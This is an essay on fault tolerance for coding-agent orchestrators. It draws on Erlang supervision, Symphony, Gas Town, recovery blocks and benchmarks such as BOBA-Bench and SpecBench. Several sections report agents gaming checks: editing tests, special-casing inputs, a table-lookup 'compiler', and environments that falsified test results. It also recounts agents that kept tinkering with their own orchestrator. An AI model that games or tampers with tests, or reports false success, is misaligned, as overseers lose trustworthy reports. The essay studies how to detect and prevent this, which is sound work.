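Supervisors form a tree. Each one watches workers or other supervisors and can start, stop and restart them. Armstrong distinguishes two types. An OR supervisor restarts only the child that died, which suits independent work such as unrelated bug fixes. An AND supervisor stops all its children and restarts them together, which suits work whose parts depend on each other. Suppose one agent is designing a database while another writes code against it. If the first dies and its replacement chooses different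 column names, the second agent's code won't work, so it should start again too.

Restarting a worker doesn't help if it then crashes on the same bad input. Erlang's standard libraries, called OTP, therefore limit restarts. According to *OTP Design Principles*, each supervisor has a maximum number of restarts and a period in seconds. If it exceeds that number within the period, it stops all its children and then itself. The supervisor above it either restarts it or stops as well, so the failure moves up the supervision tree. The default is one restart in five seconds, so a second crash within five seconds triggers the escalation.

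Restart limits multiply across levels. If two levels each allow ten restarts, a worker below them can restart 100 times before the top supervisor gives up. If each attempt takes an agent half an hour, that is 50 hours of work. The Erlang/OTP documentation suggests allowing at most three restarts at the top in such a case. Erlang/OTP also lets a programmer set a worker to restart only if it ends abnormally. This setting is the closest to how an orchestrator treats a coding agent, which counts as finished if it ends normally, whatever it delivered.

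All of this depends on workers that die when something is wrong. Armstrong therefore asks programmers to write "well-behaved functions", and gives four rules for them:

1. The program follows its specification exactly, even where the specification is silly.
2. Where the specification is silent, the function raises an exception, an error signal that kills the process unless some code catches it.
3. The exception carries enough information for somebody to find the fault later.
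4. Requirements such as a time limit become assertions, which are checks inside the running program that raise an exception when they fail.

The second rule matters most for agents. In Armstrong's example, a specification gives a microprocessor's load instruction the code 1 and its store instruction the code 2, but gives no code for jump. The programmer can't know the right answer, so the program should crash when it reaches a jump instruction. Armstrong complains that many programmers treat such gaps as "an opportunity for creative guess-work". A language model that assigns jump the code 3 is also guessing, and it returns a finished program with no sign that anything was missing.

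### Symphony

Symphony is an orchestrator that OpenAI engineers built for Codex, the company's coding agent. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) write in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* that most of their engineers could comfortably manage three to five agent sessions at once. Beyond that, they forgot which session was doing what and had to debug long tasks that had stalled halfway. Symphony gives every open ticket on a project board its own agent and working directory, and software monitors the agents. On some teams, the number of merged changes rose by 500% in the first three weeks. That figure measures output and is weak evidence of how many of the changes were correct.

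Symphony draws directly on Erlang. It is mainly a written specification, but its reference version is in Elixir, which runs on Erlang's virtual machine. Kotliarskyi and colleagues chose Elixir because it supports supervising many processes at once. In Symphony, each attempt at a ticket ends in one of five states.

| End state | Cause | Symphony's response |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | The agent completes its turn and the run ends normally | Check the ticket again after one second |
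| Failed | The agent reports an error, or its process exits early | Retry after a delay |
| Timed out | One turn exceeds its limit, by default an hour | Retry after a delay |
| Stalled | The agent produces no event for more than five minutes | Kill the agent and retry after a delay |
| Cancelled | The ticket no longer has an active status | Stop the agent |

Symphony checks for stalls every 30 seconds by default, measuring the time since the agent's last event of any kind. An agent that repeats the same steps without progress never counts as stalled while it keeps producing output, though it may still reach the one-hour limit on a turn (one stretch of work in answer to one message).

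The delay before a retry depends on the number of the attempt, *n*:

delay = min(10 s × 2^(*n* − 1), 300 s)

The first delay is 10 seconds, and each later delay is twice as long as the one before, up to a cap of 300 seconds, which the sixth delay reaches. This is a sensible way to treat a transient fault because the first six delays add up to 610 seconds, a little over ten minutes, which gives a short outage at the model's provider time to pass.

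Symphony handles permanent faults less well. Its settings cap the retry delay but not the number of retries, so a ticket whose agent always fails at once gets about twelve new attempts an hour until somebody changes its status. OTP's restart limit exists to prevent this. Symphony also has no built-in step that passes such a ticket to a stronger model or a person. A team can vary the instructions on a retry, because the prompt template can use the attempt number.

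The fresh start is also only partial, because Symphony begins a new conversation for each attempt but keeps the ticket's working directory. Any files the last agent broke, including tests it edited, are still there for the next agent unless the team adds a clean-up script.

The way Symphony decides that a ticket is finished matters most for false successes. After each turn, Symphony reads the ticket's status and, if the ticket is still active, gives the agent another turn in the same conversation, up to 20 by default. Work stops when the status changes, and the coding agent usually makes that change itself, with tools that the team gives it. Symphony only reads the board, so its acceptance check is usually the agent's own report.

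An agent that has added a special case for 29 February 2024 can move its ticket to "Human Review" and end the run normally. In that workflow, a person looks at the result next. But the specification lets each team define its own workflow, and an agent that can move a ticket to "Human Review" may also be able to move it straight to "Done". If it does, Symphony deletes the working directory, including anything that might have shown a reviewer how the agent produced the result.

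Retrying is also awkward when an agent has a question. In the high-trust setup that the specification gives as an example, an attempt fails as soon as the agent asks a person for input. The agent has followed Armstrong's second rule by stopping at a gap in its instructions. But the next attempt starts from the same ticket with the same gap, and the attempt that finally counts as a success may be one in which the agent guessed. The specification also allows other setups, including one that passes the question to an operator.

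### Gas Town

Gas Town (2026), by the programmer Steve Yegge, is an open-source orchestrator for teams of 20 to 30 coding agents. It has many more layers than Symphony, and most of them are agents. A person, called the Overseer, gives instructions to a coordinating agent, the Mayor, which assigns tasks to workers.

A chain of watchdogs keeps the workers going. The first is the Daemon, an ordinary program that runs a check every three minutes. The Daemon can tell whether a session exists, but not whether the agent in it is stuck or thinking, so it starts Boot, an agent that makes one decision and exits. Boot examines the Deacon, a long-running agent that patrols every project and records a timestamp at the start of each round. If the timestamp is less than five minutes old, Boot does nothing. Between five and fifteen minutes, it nudges the Deacon if mail is waiting. After fifteen minutes,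 it wakes the Deacon whether or not there is mail. The Deacon watches the Witnesses, one for each project, and each Witness watches that project's workers.

Gas Town's *Daemon/Boot/Deacon Watchdog Chain* rejects the simpler design, in which the Deacon decides for itself when to wake, because a hung Deacon cannot detect that it has hung. Boot also starts with an empty conversation every time, so its judgement does not depend on hours of accumulated text. Erlang's designers would give the same two arguments for an outside supervisor and a clean restart.

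Gas Town's *Dog Infrastructure* describes a later design in which a small program checks a suspect session before killing it. The program asks for the word "ALIVE" up to three times, waiting 60, 120 and then 240 seconds for a reply. It kills the session if the word has not appeared after those seven minutes, and otherwise leaves it running, whatever the state of its work.

A worker that cannot continue can also file an escalation with a severity of critical, high or medium. The severity determines how far the problem goes up the chain from the Deacon to the Mayor to the human Overseer. The protocol also routes some problems by type, so a security emergency goes straight to the Overseer, while a choice between two designs goes to the Deacon first. Whoever receives the escalation either resolves it or forwards it.

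Escalation handles gaps in a specification better than a plain retry does. Gas Town instructs workers to escalate when requirements are ambiguous. The worker writes down the question and the options, files the escalation and exits with the status "escalated". This applies Armstrong's second rule and adds a place to send the question. However, it depends on the worker recognising the ambiguity. The other triggers are an expired timer, a worker making no progress and a failed merge, so a worker that is confidently wrong sets off none of them.

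Such a worker's first real obstacle is the merge. Workers never put code directly into the main version of a project. When one declares its task done, the Refinery adds its change to a batch, combines the changes and runs the project's verification checks on the result. If the checks pass, the whole batch goes in. If they fail, the Refinery repeatedly halves the batch to find the change at fault. Three rounds are enough to find one bad change among eight. The Refinery merges the good changes and has the bad one fixed or reassigned.

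This gate is the only step in the chain where an error in the result can itself trigger a response. It catches only the errors its checks detect. If those checks are tests stored in the same project, the combined code includes any edits the workers made to them.

The rest of the monitoring concerns activity. Gas Town's problem view sorts agents into five health states:

| State | Condition |
|---|---|
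| GUPP violation | Assigned work, and no progress for an extended period |
| Stalled | Assigned work, and reduced progress |
| Zombie | The terminal session has died |
| Working | Normal progress |
| Idle | No assigned work |

A worker becomes idle after delivering its fix, whether that fix is a sound repair or a special case for one date.

By August 2026 Yegge had given up the system. In his account, quoted by Willison (2026), Gas Town worked "brilliantly" with Claude Opus models up to 4.6 and "fell apart at the seams" with 4.7. He says the new model always had "just two more things" to do, usually to Gas Town itself, and never became ready for real work. He adds that the system had other problems and that he had only used it to build itself.

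This is one person's recollection, without measurements, but it fits the pattern of the health states. Agents that are busy improving their own orchestrator have not crashed, and an activity monitor would probably list them as working. Restarting them would not have helped either, because the fault was permanent and each restart brought back the same model with the same tendency.

### What a change of method adds to retries

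*Escalate on Failure* (Hudes, 2026) tested whether a particular response to failure helps, which neither Yegge's impressions nor Symphony's output figures show. The test used 225 programming exercises in six languages and a model running on a single workstation. The model writes a solution, and a program runs the exercise's tests. If they fail, the model sees the output and tries again. Work on the exercise stops once the tests pass, and no judge or router takes part in the decision.

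In the baseline, the model had ten fast tries, in which it answers without reasoning at length first, and it solved 205 exercises. In the other schedules, it had two to four fast tries before switching to its slower reasoning mode, and each run solved between 215 and 222. The table gives the main schedules, with one figure per run.

| Schedule | Conversation at the switch | Exercises solved | Solved by reasoning, of those still open |
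|---|---|---|---|
| 10 fast | No switch | 205 | None |
| 4 fast, 4 reasoning | Kept | 216, 215, 217 | 15 of 24, 16 of 26, 16 of 24 |
| 4 fast, 4 reasoning | Fresh | 222, 219 | 21 of 24, 17 of 23 |
| 2 fast, 4 reasoning | Kept | 220, 216 | 51 of 56, 56 of 65 |
| 2 fast, 4 reasoning | Fresh | 222, 219 | 59 of 62, 52 of 58 |

Plain retries soon solved few additional exercises. In the baseline, the second try solved 83 exercises, the third 23 and the fourth 2. The next six tries solved 7 of the 27 remaining exercises. Switching to reasoning after the fourth try solved at least 15 of a similar number. This supports a hierarchy that changes something after a few failures over one that repeats the same attempt with longer and longer pauses.

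The change did not have to be a different model. Hudes also tested a schedule that gave the last two tries to a second model. That schedule solved 219 exercises in each of two runs, within the range the first model reached alone. The second model may help a little, but two runs are too few to tell.

The evidence on fresh conversations is weaker. After four fast tries, reasoning tries that started a fresh conversation solved 38 of the 47 remaining exercises, while those that continued the old one solved 47 of 74. All six comparisons between individual runs favoured the fresh conversation, as did three of the four comparisons after two fast tries. The differences are a few exercises, and two identical runs could disagree on as many as nine, so Hudes calls the benefit likely but modest. Every run that started a fresh conversation also switched the model to reasoning, so the experiment doesn't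 show what a restart achieves alone.

Hudes also found signs of both transient and permanent faults. In six earlier runs with two tries each, about a third of the exercises changed between solved and unsolved from one run to the next, even with the model's deliberate randomness turned off. These runs used three different programs to serve the model, which may account for some of the changes. The model never solved one C++ exercise in any of fifteen runs. In one run of the two-model schedule, six exercises that it never solved took up 78 of the 219 minutes, which is a good argument for a limit like OTP's.

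The escalating runs behind this gain took from 2 hours 17 minutes to 5 hours, compared with 2 hours 7 minutes for the baseline. There was only one baseline run, and Hudes chose the switching points after seeing results on the same exercises, so the exact margin may not carry over to other tasks.

A more basic limit is that the experiment counts every pass as a success, so it can't detect false ones. Nobody ran hidden tests or read the solutions to see whether they did the task. Most passes are probably sound, because the exercises are small and come with complete test suites. But the gain came from tries made after the model had seen several rounds of test output, which it could have used to fit a solution to the tests. Every extra try also gave a wrong solution another chance to pass. An unknown number of the 10 to 17 additional passes may therefore be false.

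### Workers that do not crash

The main objection to this approach is that it needs workers that fail visibly, and agents often don't. Armstrong acknowledges this dependence. He writes that the run-time system "has no idea" what an error is, because it just runs code, and that its only hint is an exception. He would like to define an error as a gap between what a system does and what it should do, but real systems seldom have a complete specification, so he falls back on the intuitive idea of an error as something that crashes the program. In most programs, a supervisor's goal then counts as achieved if a certain function returned without an exception, a standard that the date parser's special case meets.

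An early version of this objection to Gas Town came from dehora, in *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town*. Agents that pick the wrong tool, or the right one at the wrong time, return a plausible but incorrect result: "The system doesn't crash. It confidently does the wrong thing." In dehora's reading, Gas Town does nothing about such results because its main purpose is to keep agents making progress. Its first rule is that an agent must run any work it finds assigned to it. This reading overlooks the merge gate but describes the watchdogs fairly.

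Defenders of restarting can reply that Armstrong relied on programmers, not the run-time system, to decide what counted as an error. He gave them four rules for turning their knowledge of correct behaviour into exceptions. Developers of agent systems can similarly add assertions, automated tests and human review until wrong work produces a visible failure, which the ordinary hierarchy can then handle. Symphony's developers did this when an agent produced something that "completely missed the mark". They left the result alone and added checks and instructions so that the next agent would do better. The additions included tests of the whole application and a way for agents to operate it through a browser.

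The reply is convincing for honest errors. Suppose the date parser's project gains a test that tries every combination of day and month from 1900 to 2100 and raises an exception wherever the parser disagrees with a trusted calendar library. The special case for 2024 fails on 29 February 1904, the first leap day in that range. The rule that every fourth year is a leap year fails on 29 February 1900, which it accepts but the library rejects. Both faults now raise an exception, which can trigger a retry, a reasoning mode or a stronger model and gives it a specific error to fix. Few tasks come with a trusted reference like this, but partial checks are often easy to write.

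The reply is weaker against gamed checks, because Armstrong's programmers were not trying to get past their own assertions. An agent that can edit the project can game the new test like the old ones. Symphony's developers also required Codex to generate every line in their project's repository, which would include the automated tests, so the tests meant to expose a bad worker came from the same kind of worker. Human review is then the only independent part of the reply, and they built Symphony because human attention was scarce.

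## The case for checks that the agent cannot reach

An agent can game any test it can edit. The next approach keeps the escalation hierarchy but moves the acceptance check out of the agent's control. Such a check turns a false success into an ordinary failed test, which a retry or a stronger model can deal with. Engineers reached this idea long before AI agents existed, while working on flight-control software, computer networks and faulty processors.

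### Recovery blocks

In the 1970s a group at Newcastle University looked for ways to keep software running despite mistakes in its own design. Horning, Lauer and colleagues (1974), in *A program structure for error detection and recovery*, proposed a structure for this. A 1975 paper by Randell introduced it as the "recovery block", as Randell and Xu (2025) recount in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*. Melliar-Smith (1983), who worked on the 1974 paper, sets out the steps in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA:

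1. The system keeps a checkpoint, which is enough information to restore the state from before the work began.
2. The primary routine does the work.
3. An acceptance test examines the result. If the result passes, the program carries on.
4. If the result fails the test, or the routine crashes or runs out of time, the system rolls back to the checkpoint and so removes every effect of the attempt.
5. An alternate routine, which does the job in a different way, starts from the restored state and faces the same test.
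6. If no alternate passes, the whole block fails. The larger block around it then rolls back and tries its own alternate.

In this escalation hierarchy, a wrong answer triggers the same response as a crash, whereas Erlang's supervisors respond only to crashes. The test checks results for the program that requested the work, and it stays the same whichever routine produced them.

The test can be weak, however. In Melliar-Smith's example, a block sorts a list of numbers. To save time, the test checks only that the output is in order and has the same sum as the input, not that it contains exactly the same numbers. A routine that turned 5, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3 would pass.

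Melliar-Smith worked out how much this matters. Let *f* be the probability that a routine makes an error, and *g* the probability that the test misses it, which is the false acceptance rate. If errors are rare, the probability that a wrong result leaves the block is about

*E* ≈ *g* × *f*

With *f* at 1 in 100 and *g* at 1 in 10, the probability that the block passes a wrong result, *gf*, is 1 in 1,000. The formula doesn't include the number of alternates, because extra alternates make the block less likely to give up but don't stop it from passing a wrong result. If each routine contains *M* smaller recovery blocks, nested many levels deep, the probability becomes *gf* / (1 − *gM*). The structure then helps only if *gM* is below 1, so that each test catches more errors than the blocks inside it let through. Agents on hard tasks fail too often for these approximations to be accurate, but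 *g* is still important.

Both formulas also assume that the test and the routines fail independently. If the same misunderstanding of the task shaped both, the test will miss the resulting error. Melliar-Smith expected most of the errors left in carefully validated flight software to be of this kind, and concluded that recovery blocks alone could not make the software reliable enough. An agent that writes both the code and the tests comes close to this worst case.

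The report excludes "intelligent" systems that determine their own goals and algorithms because nobody yet understood them well enough to consider their reliability. But one of its precautions suits agents well. A test should confirm that the right things changed and that nothing else did. For a coding agent, this means comparing the list of changed files with what the task could reasonably require, which would reveal an edited test at once.

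### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, asked where in a large system a check belongs. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. A disk may return bad data, a program may copy it wrongly, the network may lose part of it, or either computer may crash. Engineers could strengthen every step they know about and still overlook one, but a single check on the finished copy covers every step, including those nobody thought of. The receiving program can read the copy back from its disk and compute a checksum, a short number that depends on the whole file. If this differs from the original's checksum, the transfer starts again.

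A network at M.I.T. checked data on each hop between gateways, the computers that link local networks, but not inside the gateways themselves. Programmers assumed that the hop checks made transmission reliable. Then one gateway began to swap two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes, which damaged some of an operating system's source files. The owners had to correct the files by hand from old listings.

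An agent's own test run is like the check on a single hop. It gives some evidence about the code in the agent's workspace, but the code still has to work for whoever uses it, which for the date parser might be a hotel's booking program on 29 February 2028. Saltzer and colleagues make a similar point about delivery receipts. Knowing that a message arrived is of little use to the sender, because what matters is whether the receiving application acted on it. Likewise, an orchestrator that treats a normal exit as success has evidence only that the agent finished, not that its code works for the user.

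"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" calls its argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, because checks along the way can save a lot of time. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only 37% of the time (0.99^100). Quick early checks reduce the number of full retries. By the same reasoning, an agent should run its own tests, but they can't replace the final check.

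### Processors that compute wrongly

Most system software relies on processors that either work or stop. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) reports that some of Google's processor cores, the units of a chip that execute instructions, instead calculate wrongly, and often the wrong result is the only symptom. *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, gives the rate as a few such cores per several thousand machines. Google's engineers discovered them when a data-analysis system began to give wrong answers. A correct change to a software library had made servers use some rare instructions more often, and a few machines executed those instructions wrongly.

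The post also covers a case from Facebook, where one core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. The same core correctly gave 142 for the power of 52. A program that used this calculation to find the size of a file treated the file as empty and never saved it. The machine's logs showed no fault.

Another bad core, at Google, miscomputed AES, a standard encryption method. When it encrypted data and then decrypted it, the original came back, so a test that ran only on that core would have passed. Decryption on any other core produced gibberish. An agent that tests its code against its own misunderstanding of the task has the same problem, because only a check outside the agent can reveal the mismatch.

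*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee et al., 2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million at Google can corrupt data silently, although all of them passed their manufacturers' tests. Among the machines of one server type that Google found to have defective chips of any kind, tests before deployment caught 12%, later tests on idle or withdrawn machines caught 29%, monitoring for suspicious events caught 49%, and checks inside important applications caught the last 10%. The application checks caught defects that every other method had missed, and because they faced only those defects, the 10% understates what they could find alone.

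### How to put a check out of reach

Unlike a defective core, an agent can respond to the tests it faces. It can read them, edit them or interfere with the program that runs them, so an independent check also needs protection. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Cuadron and Gupta at Amazon (2026), describes a well-protected grader in its benchmark, BOBA-Bench.

The first step is to keep the tests out of the workspace until the agent has submitted. Hiding the tests nearly ended the cheating in ImpossibleBench, because an agent can't write a special case for an input it has never seen and can't guess. The answer must also be out of reach, so BOBA-Bench cuts off the network and rebuilds each project's change history to contain nothing later than the starting point.

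When the agent stops, the grader copies its work and tests the copy. The agent can't alter the work during grading, and the tests leave nothing in the workspace. Cuadron and Gupta ran one experiment with and without this precaution. Without it, the grader ran each request's hidden tests in the agent's own container, where they remained during later requests. Success rates were 4 to 5 percentage points higher in this version for the two models with clean runs in both. The leftover tests showed agents when they had broken existing behaviour and revealed names that later requests would use.

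The copy then goes to a separate container. Tests that run where the agent has worked are exposed to anything it left there, the flaw that BenchJack exploited in SWE-bench. The BOBA-Bench grader starts from a fresh image and receives only the folder where git, the version-control program, stores the project's saved changes. Only an administrator account can read the hidden test files, and the agent's code runs under an account without special rights. The grader restores the test files before each run and counts only an explicit "passed", so a deleted, renamed or skipped test is a failure.

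Cuadron and Gupta adopted this design after an agent defeated one of their earlier checks. They had used GPT-5.6 Sol to repair software environments that failed to build, and accepted a repair if the developers' real changes then passed the tests. An audit found environments that falsified test results or gave the developers' changes special treatment. They write that the acceptance check "had run inside the artifact it certified". They discarded all 32 environments that the audit flagged.

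Tests check only the final files, so they can't show whether an agent copied a fix or searched the grader's memory for an answer. The log of the agent's actions contains that evidence. The scaffold is well placed to keep this log because every command passes through it and it can write to storage that the agent's container cannot access. Ghosh's Truthgate also signs its record. A project's git history is weaker evidence because the agent creates it. The strictest version of the BOBA-Bench grader therefore requires exactly one commit per request, in order, and rejects rewritten histories.

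Cuadron and Gupta tested the grader with 20 kinds of deliberate cheat, and all of them scored zero. They also scanned 26,355 agent runs and found no confirmed case of an agent defeating the grader. They concede that no set of tests can prevent a program from treating particular inputs specially, but hiding the inputs forces the agent to guess them.

### What agents do without an outside verdict

BOBA-Bench measures how agents perform when nobody tells them the grader's verdict. Cuadron and Gupta divided the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains, each with 20 consecutive requests. Language models wrote the requests from the tests that the developers had added. The agent receives one request at a time, in a new conversation, and works on the code as it left it after the previous request. It never learns whether the hidden tests passed or that it is working on a chain. Ten agents,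 each a different model in the same scaffold, attempted every chain eight times. A chain is complete if the final code passes the hidden tests for all 20 requests, along with the project's original tests.

On average, the agents completed 95% of requests when they handled each one separately, starting from verified code, but only 51% of chains. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains, at 66.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 the fewest, at 39.2%. The average was 39% under a stricter count, in which every request must pass at its own step and no working test may break.

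Most of this drop is simple arithmetic. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each of 20 independent requests would complete all of them 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), which is close to the strict figure. The 51% is higher because agents later repaired some of their mistakes. The difference between 95% and 51% therefore does not show that building on a mistake does harm.

In a separate experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took cases in which an agent had submitted wrong work as finished, and gave the agent the next request without comment. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests. For three models, they also tried the same requests on the developers' code.

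| Model | Failed the next request after verified work | Failed it after an unnoticed mistake | Failed the same requests on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9% | 30.4% | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | Not tested |

Requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder than average, so the developers' code gives the fairest comparison. Compared with building on that code, building on an unnoticed mistake raised the failure rate by 9 to 19 points, although for Fable 5 the margin of error includes zero. Who wrote the code mattered much less. When the code had been verified, agents succeeded about one point less often on their own code than on the developers'. This is good evidence for an outside check, because it suggests that the agents' code is sound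 enough to build on once somebody has confirmed it is correct.

The agents could not reliably confirm that their own work was correct. They submitted it when their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. They could not reliably check each other's work either. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and could write and run its own tests. The models judged correctly 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models caught more but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The GPT models also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models', although nobody had told them who the author was. The task was harder than ordinary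 review in one respect, because an agent had already judged each wrong implementation to be finished.

### What a bare rejection achieves

Cuadron and Gupta then ran the chains again, this time telling the agent after each failed request that verification had failed. The message gave no details, and the agent had one chance to repair its work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The ten models gained between 1 and 22 points each, and for seven of them the gain exceeded the margin of error.

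In the experiment with five models, the message led agents to repair 29% to 45% of their mistakes. After a successful repair, they failed the next request 3% to 12% of the time, compared with 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. Part of that difference may be because the repaired mistakes were in easier places. For three models, Cuadron and Gupta also tried a fresh conversation on the same broken code without the message, and it did not help. A restart that keeps the files, like Symphony's, therefore cannot replace a check that detects the error.

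Repairs also caused damage. The share of chains in which a working test broke at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, and each chain needed 47 to 294 more model calls. The 59% already accounts for lasting damage, because a chain that ends with a broken test does not count as complete. But a team that releases its software after every request would pass some of the temporary breakage on to its users.

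False alarms did less harm than false acceptances. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct work at random, the work still passed after about 98% of the needless repairs. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the gain. A check that raises a few false alarms is therefore better than one that often accepts faulty work.

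### Visible tests and larger programs

The agents in BOBA-Bench had no access to the tests for the current request. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied agents that had a written specification and a set of visible tests, which they could run again and again. The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has 59 visible tests on average, which check features separately, and 93 hidden ones, which combine them. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, because the specification already calls for the combinations. Zhao and colleagues measure the difference:

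gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model could pass all or nearly all of the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the reference program. At the 90th percentile, representing the worst runs, it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000, where an agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, but none eliminated them, and longer work often made the worst cases worse.

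Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking, because an agent that honestly builds every feature but fails to connect them produces the same gap. The gap is still a useful measure of false success, since an orchestrator would accept the work in either case. Program size may matter less than the trend suggests, because the larger programs had hardly more visible tests than the smaller ones. The short tasks had about one test per 100 lines, and the longest had about one per 800. A team that adds tests as its program grows might see the gap widen more slowly.

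### Incomplete specifications

Hidden tests may also leave out part of what the user wants. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues that every check is a proxy for somebody's intention. People cannot state everything they want in advance, and often notice a missing requirement only when a result violates it. Training a model to pass the check then pushes it towards results that satisfy the check but not the intention. A stronger model finds more such results, so a check that was good enough for one model may fail for the next. The Qwen Team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding their checks as models improve. Tests cost little to run and are fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of the intention. Models used as judges cover more but are easier to exploit. Human experts cover the intention well and are hard to exploit, but there are too few of them.

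The part about training applies only weakly to a deployed agent. A model in training can adapt to its reward over many attempts, while a deployed agent may submit work just a few times to a check that its developers never used in training. Isolation also prevents even a stronger model from tampering with the tests and the grading program, as long as the isolation holds. But it doesn't make the tests cover more of the intention. The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out a procedure that can decide a given non-trivial property of behaviour for every program. An orchestrator only has to test one program on the inputs that matter, which is a much weaker requirement.

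Incomplete specifications remain a problem, even for code that comes with tests. In tasks made from real bug fixes, the Qwen Team found instructions of only a few words, references to private chats, and tests that required a spelling mistake from the original fix. Cuadron and Gupta had three models compare each of 6,688 requests with its hidden tests. All three models accepted only about 75% of the requests at the first attempt. The rest were rewritten, and 62 that remained in dispute were dropped from the benchmark. Cuadron and Gupta later had to remove 14 chains as well, because a hidden test relied on a detail of the developers' earlier code that no request mentioned.

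Faulty hidden tests of this kind do more harm than the random false alarms in BOBA-Bench because they reject good work every time. The agent cannot see why, a stronger model gets the same rejection, and the task is escalated to a person who has to discover that the test is wrong.

Melliar-Smith answered this objection by saying that testing, mathematical proof and recovery blocks all depend on a correct specification. An orchestrator can also use a partial check. Cuadron and Gupta point out that someone who tries a new feature can often tell that it is wrong without knowing why, and their bare message required only that judgment. Still, this approach works best for tasks with definite right answers. It may be hard to write a hidden test for a persuasive report or a pleasant design.

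### What repeated verdicts reveal

An agent also learns something about a hidden check each time it sees a result. If the agent is told only whether it passed, and stops at the first pass, ten submissions can end in 11 ways, with a pass on one of the ten or no pass. That is about 3.5 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 11), where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the check lists which of 93 hidden tests failed, a single result can carry up to 93 bits. An agent could use those results to fit its code to the tests, much as it would with visible ones.

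Honest agents benefit from the same details. In BOBA-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their mistakes after one bare rejection, which gave no details, and 54% to 59% after up to eight. One rejection that named the failing tests led to about as many repairs as three bare ones. The same tests triggered each rejection and graded the repair, so some repairs may fit the tests better than the request. But code repaired after a single bare rejection supported the next request about as well as verified code did, so most of those repairs were probably real.

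An orchestrator can limit the leak by using one set of hidden tests for feedback and keeping another for a single final check. It can also cap the number of submissions and replace any test whose contents it has revealed. These measures require more tests, and many projects already have too few.

The leak matters only when the tests cover less than the task. If the date parser has to handle only the years 1900 to 2100, a test that compares every date in that range with a calendar library can be public. If the agent cannot edit the test or the program that runs it, it can pass only by handling all those dates correctly.

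## The case for several agents and a vote

Hidden tests require someone who knows the right results. When nobody does, an orchestrator can give the same task to several agents and compare what they return. Plausible but wrong work is a value fault or a Byzantine fault, and the standard remedy for both is replication. Lamport and colleagues wrote that, apart from using intrinsically reliable parts, the only way they knew to build a reliable computer was to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote on their outputs.

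A vote also makes disagreement between agents a trigger for escalation. If one agent's date parser accepts 29 February 1900 and two others reject it, the orchestrator can infer that at least one parser is wrong, even though all three pass the ten visible tests.

### How many participants agreement needs

The number of agents needed depends on who collects the results. If a trusted orchestrator receives every result directly, the majority rule from Kuz and Heiser applies, and 2*f* + 1 agents are enough when up to *f* of them may be wrong. Three agents can therefore tolerate one that is wrong.

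Byzantine agreement is harder because there is no trusted collector. The participants have only each other's messages, and all the honest ones must reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues describe a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent.

If one of three generals may be a traitor, they cannot guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act alike and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because he must obey a loyal commander. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 honestly passes on what he heard. Lieutenant 1 has received the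 same messages as before, so he attacks. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 obeys the order he received and retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

A fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant repeats it to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three values he holds. If one lieutenant lies, the loyal ones each have two true copies. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants hold the same three values and therefore make the same decision. The bound for *f* traitors follows from the case of three generals. If 3*f* generals could cope with *f* traitors, three generals could each play the part of *f* of them and cope with one traitor, which is impossible. The minimum is therefore 3*f* + 1.

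Unforgeable signatures remove this limit. The two lieutenants could then show each other the commander's signed orders and see that they differed.

Most orchestrators collect each agent's result themselves, so the smaller number applies to them. The larger number matters when agents pass results to each other and settle on an answer without a trusted coordinator. Neither arrangement can correct a bad input. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless value, agreement only ensures that every processor uses the same value. Similarly, seven agents can all agree about a ticket that describes the wrong bug.

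### Separately written programs

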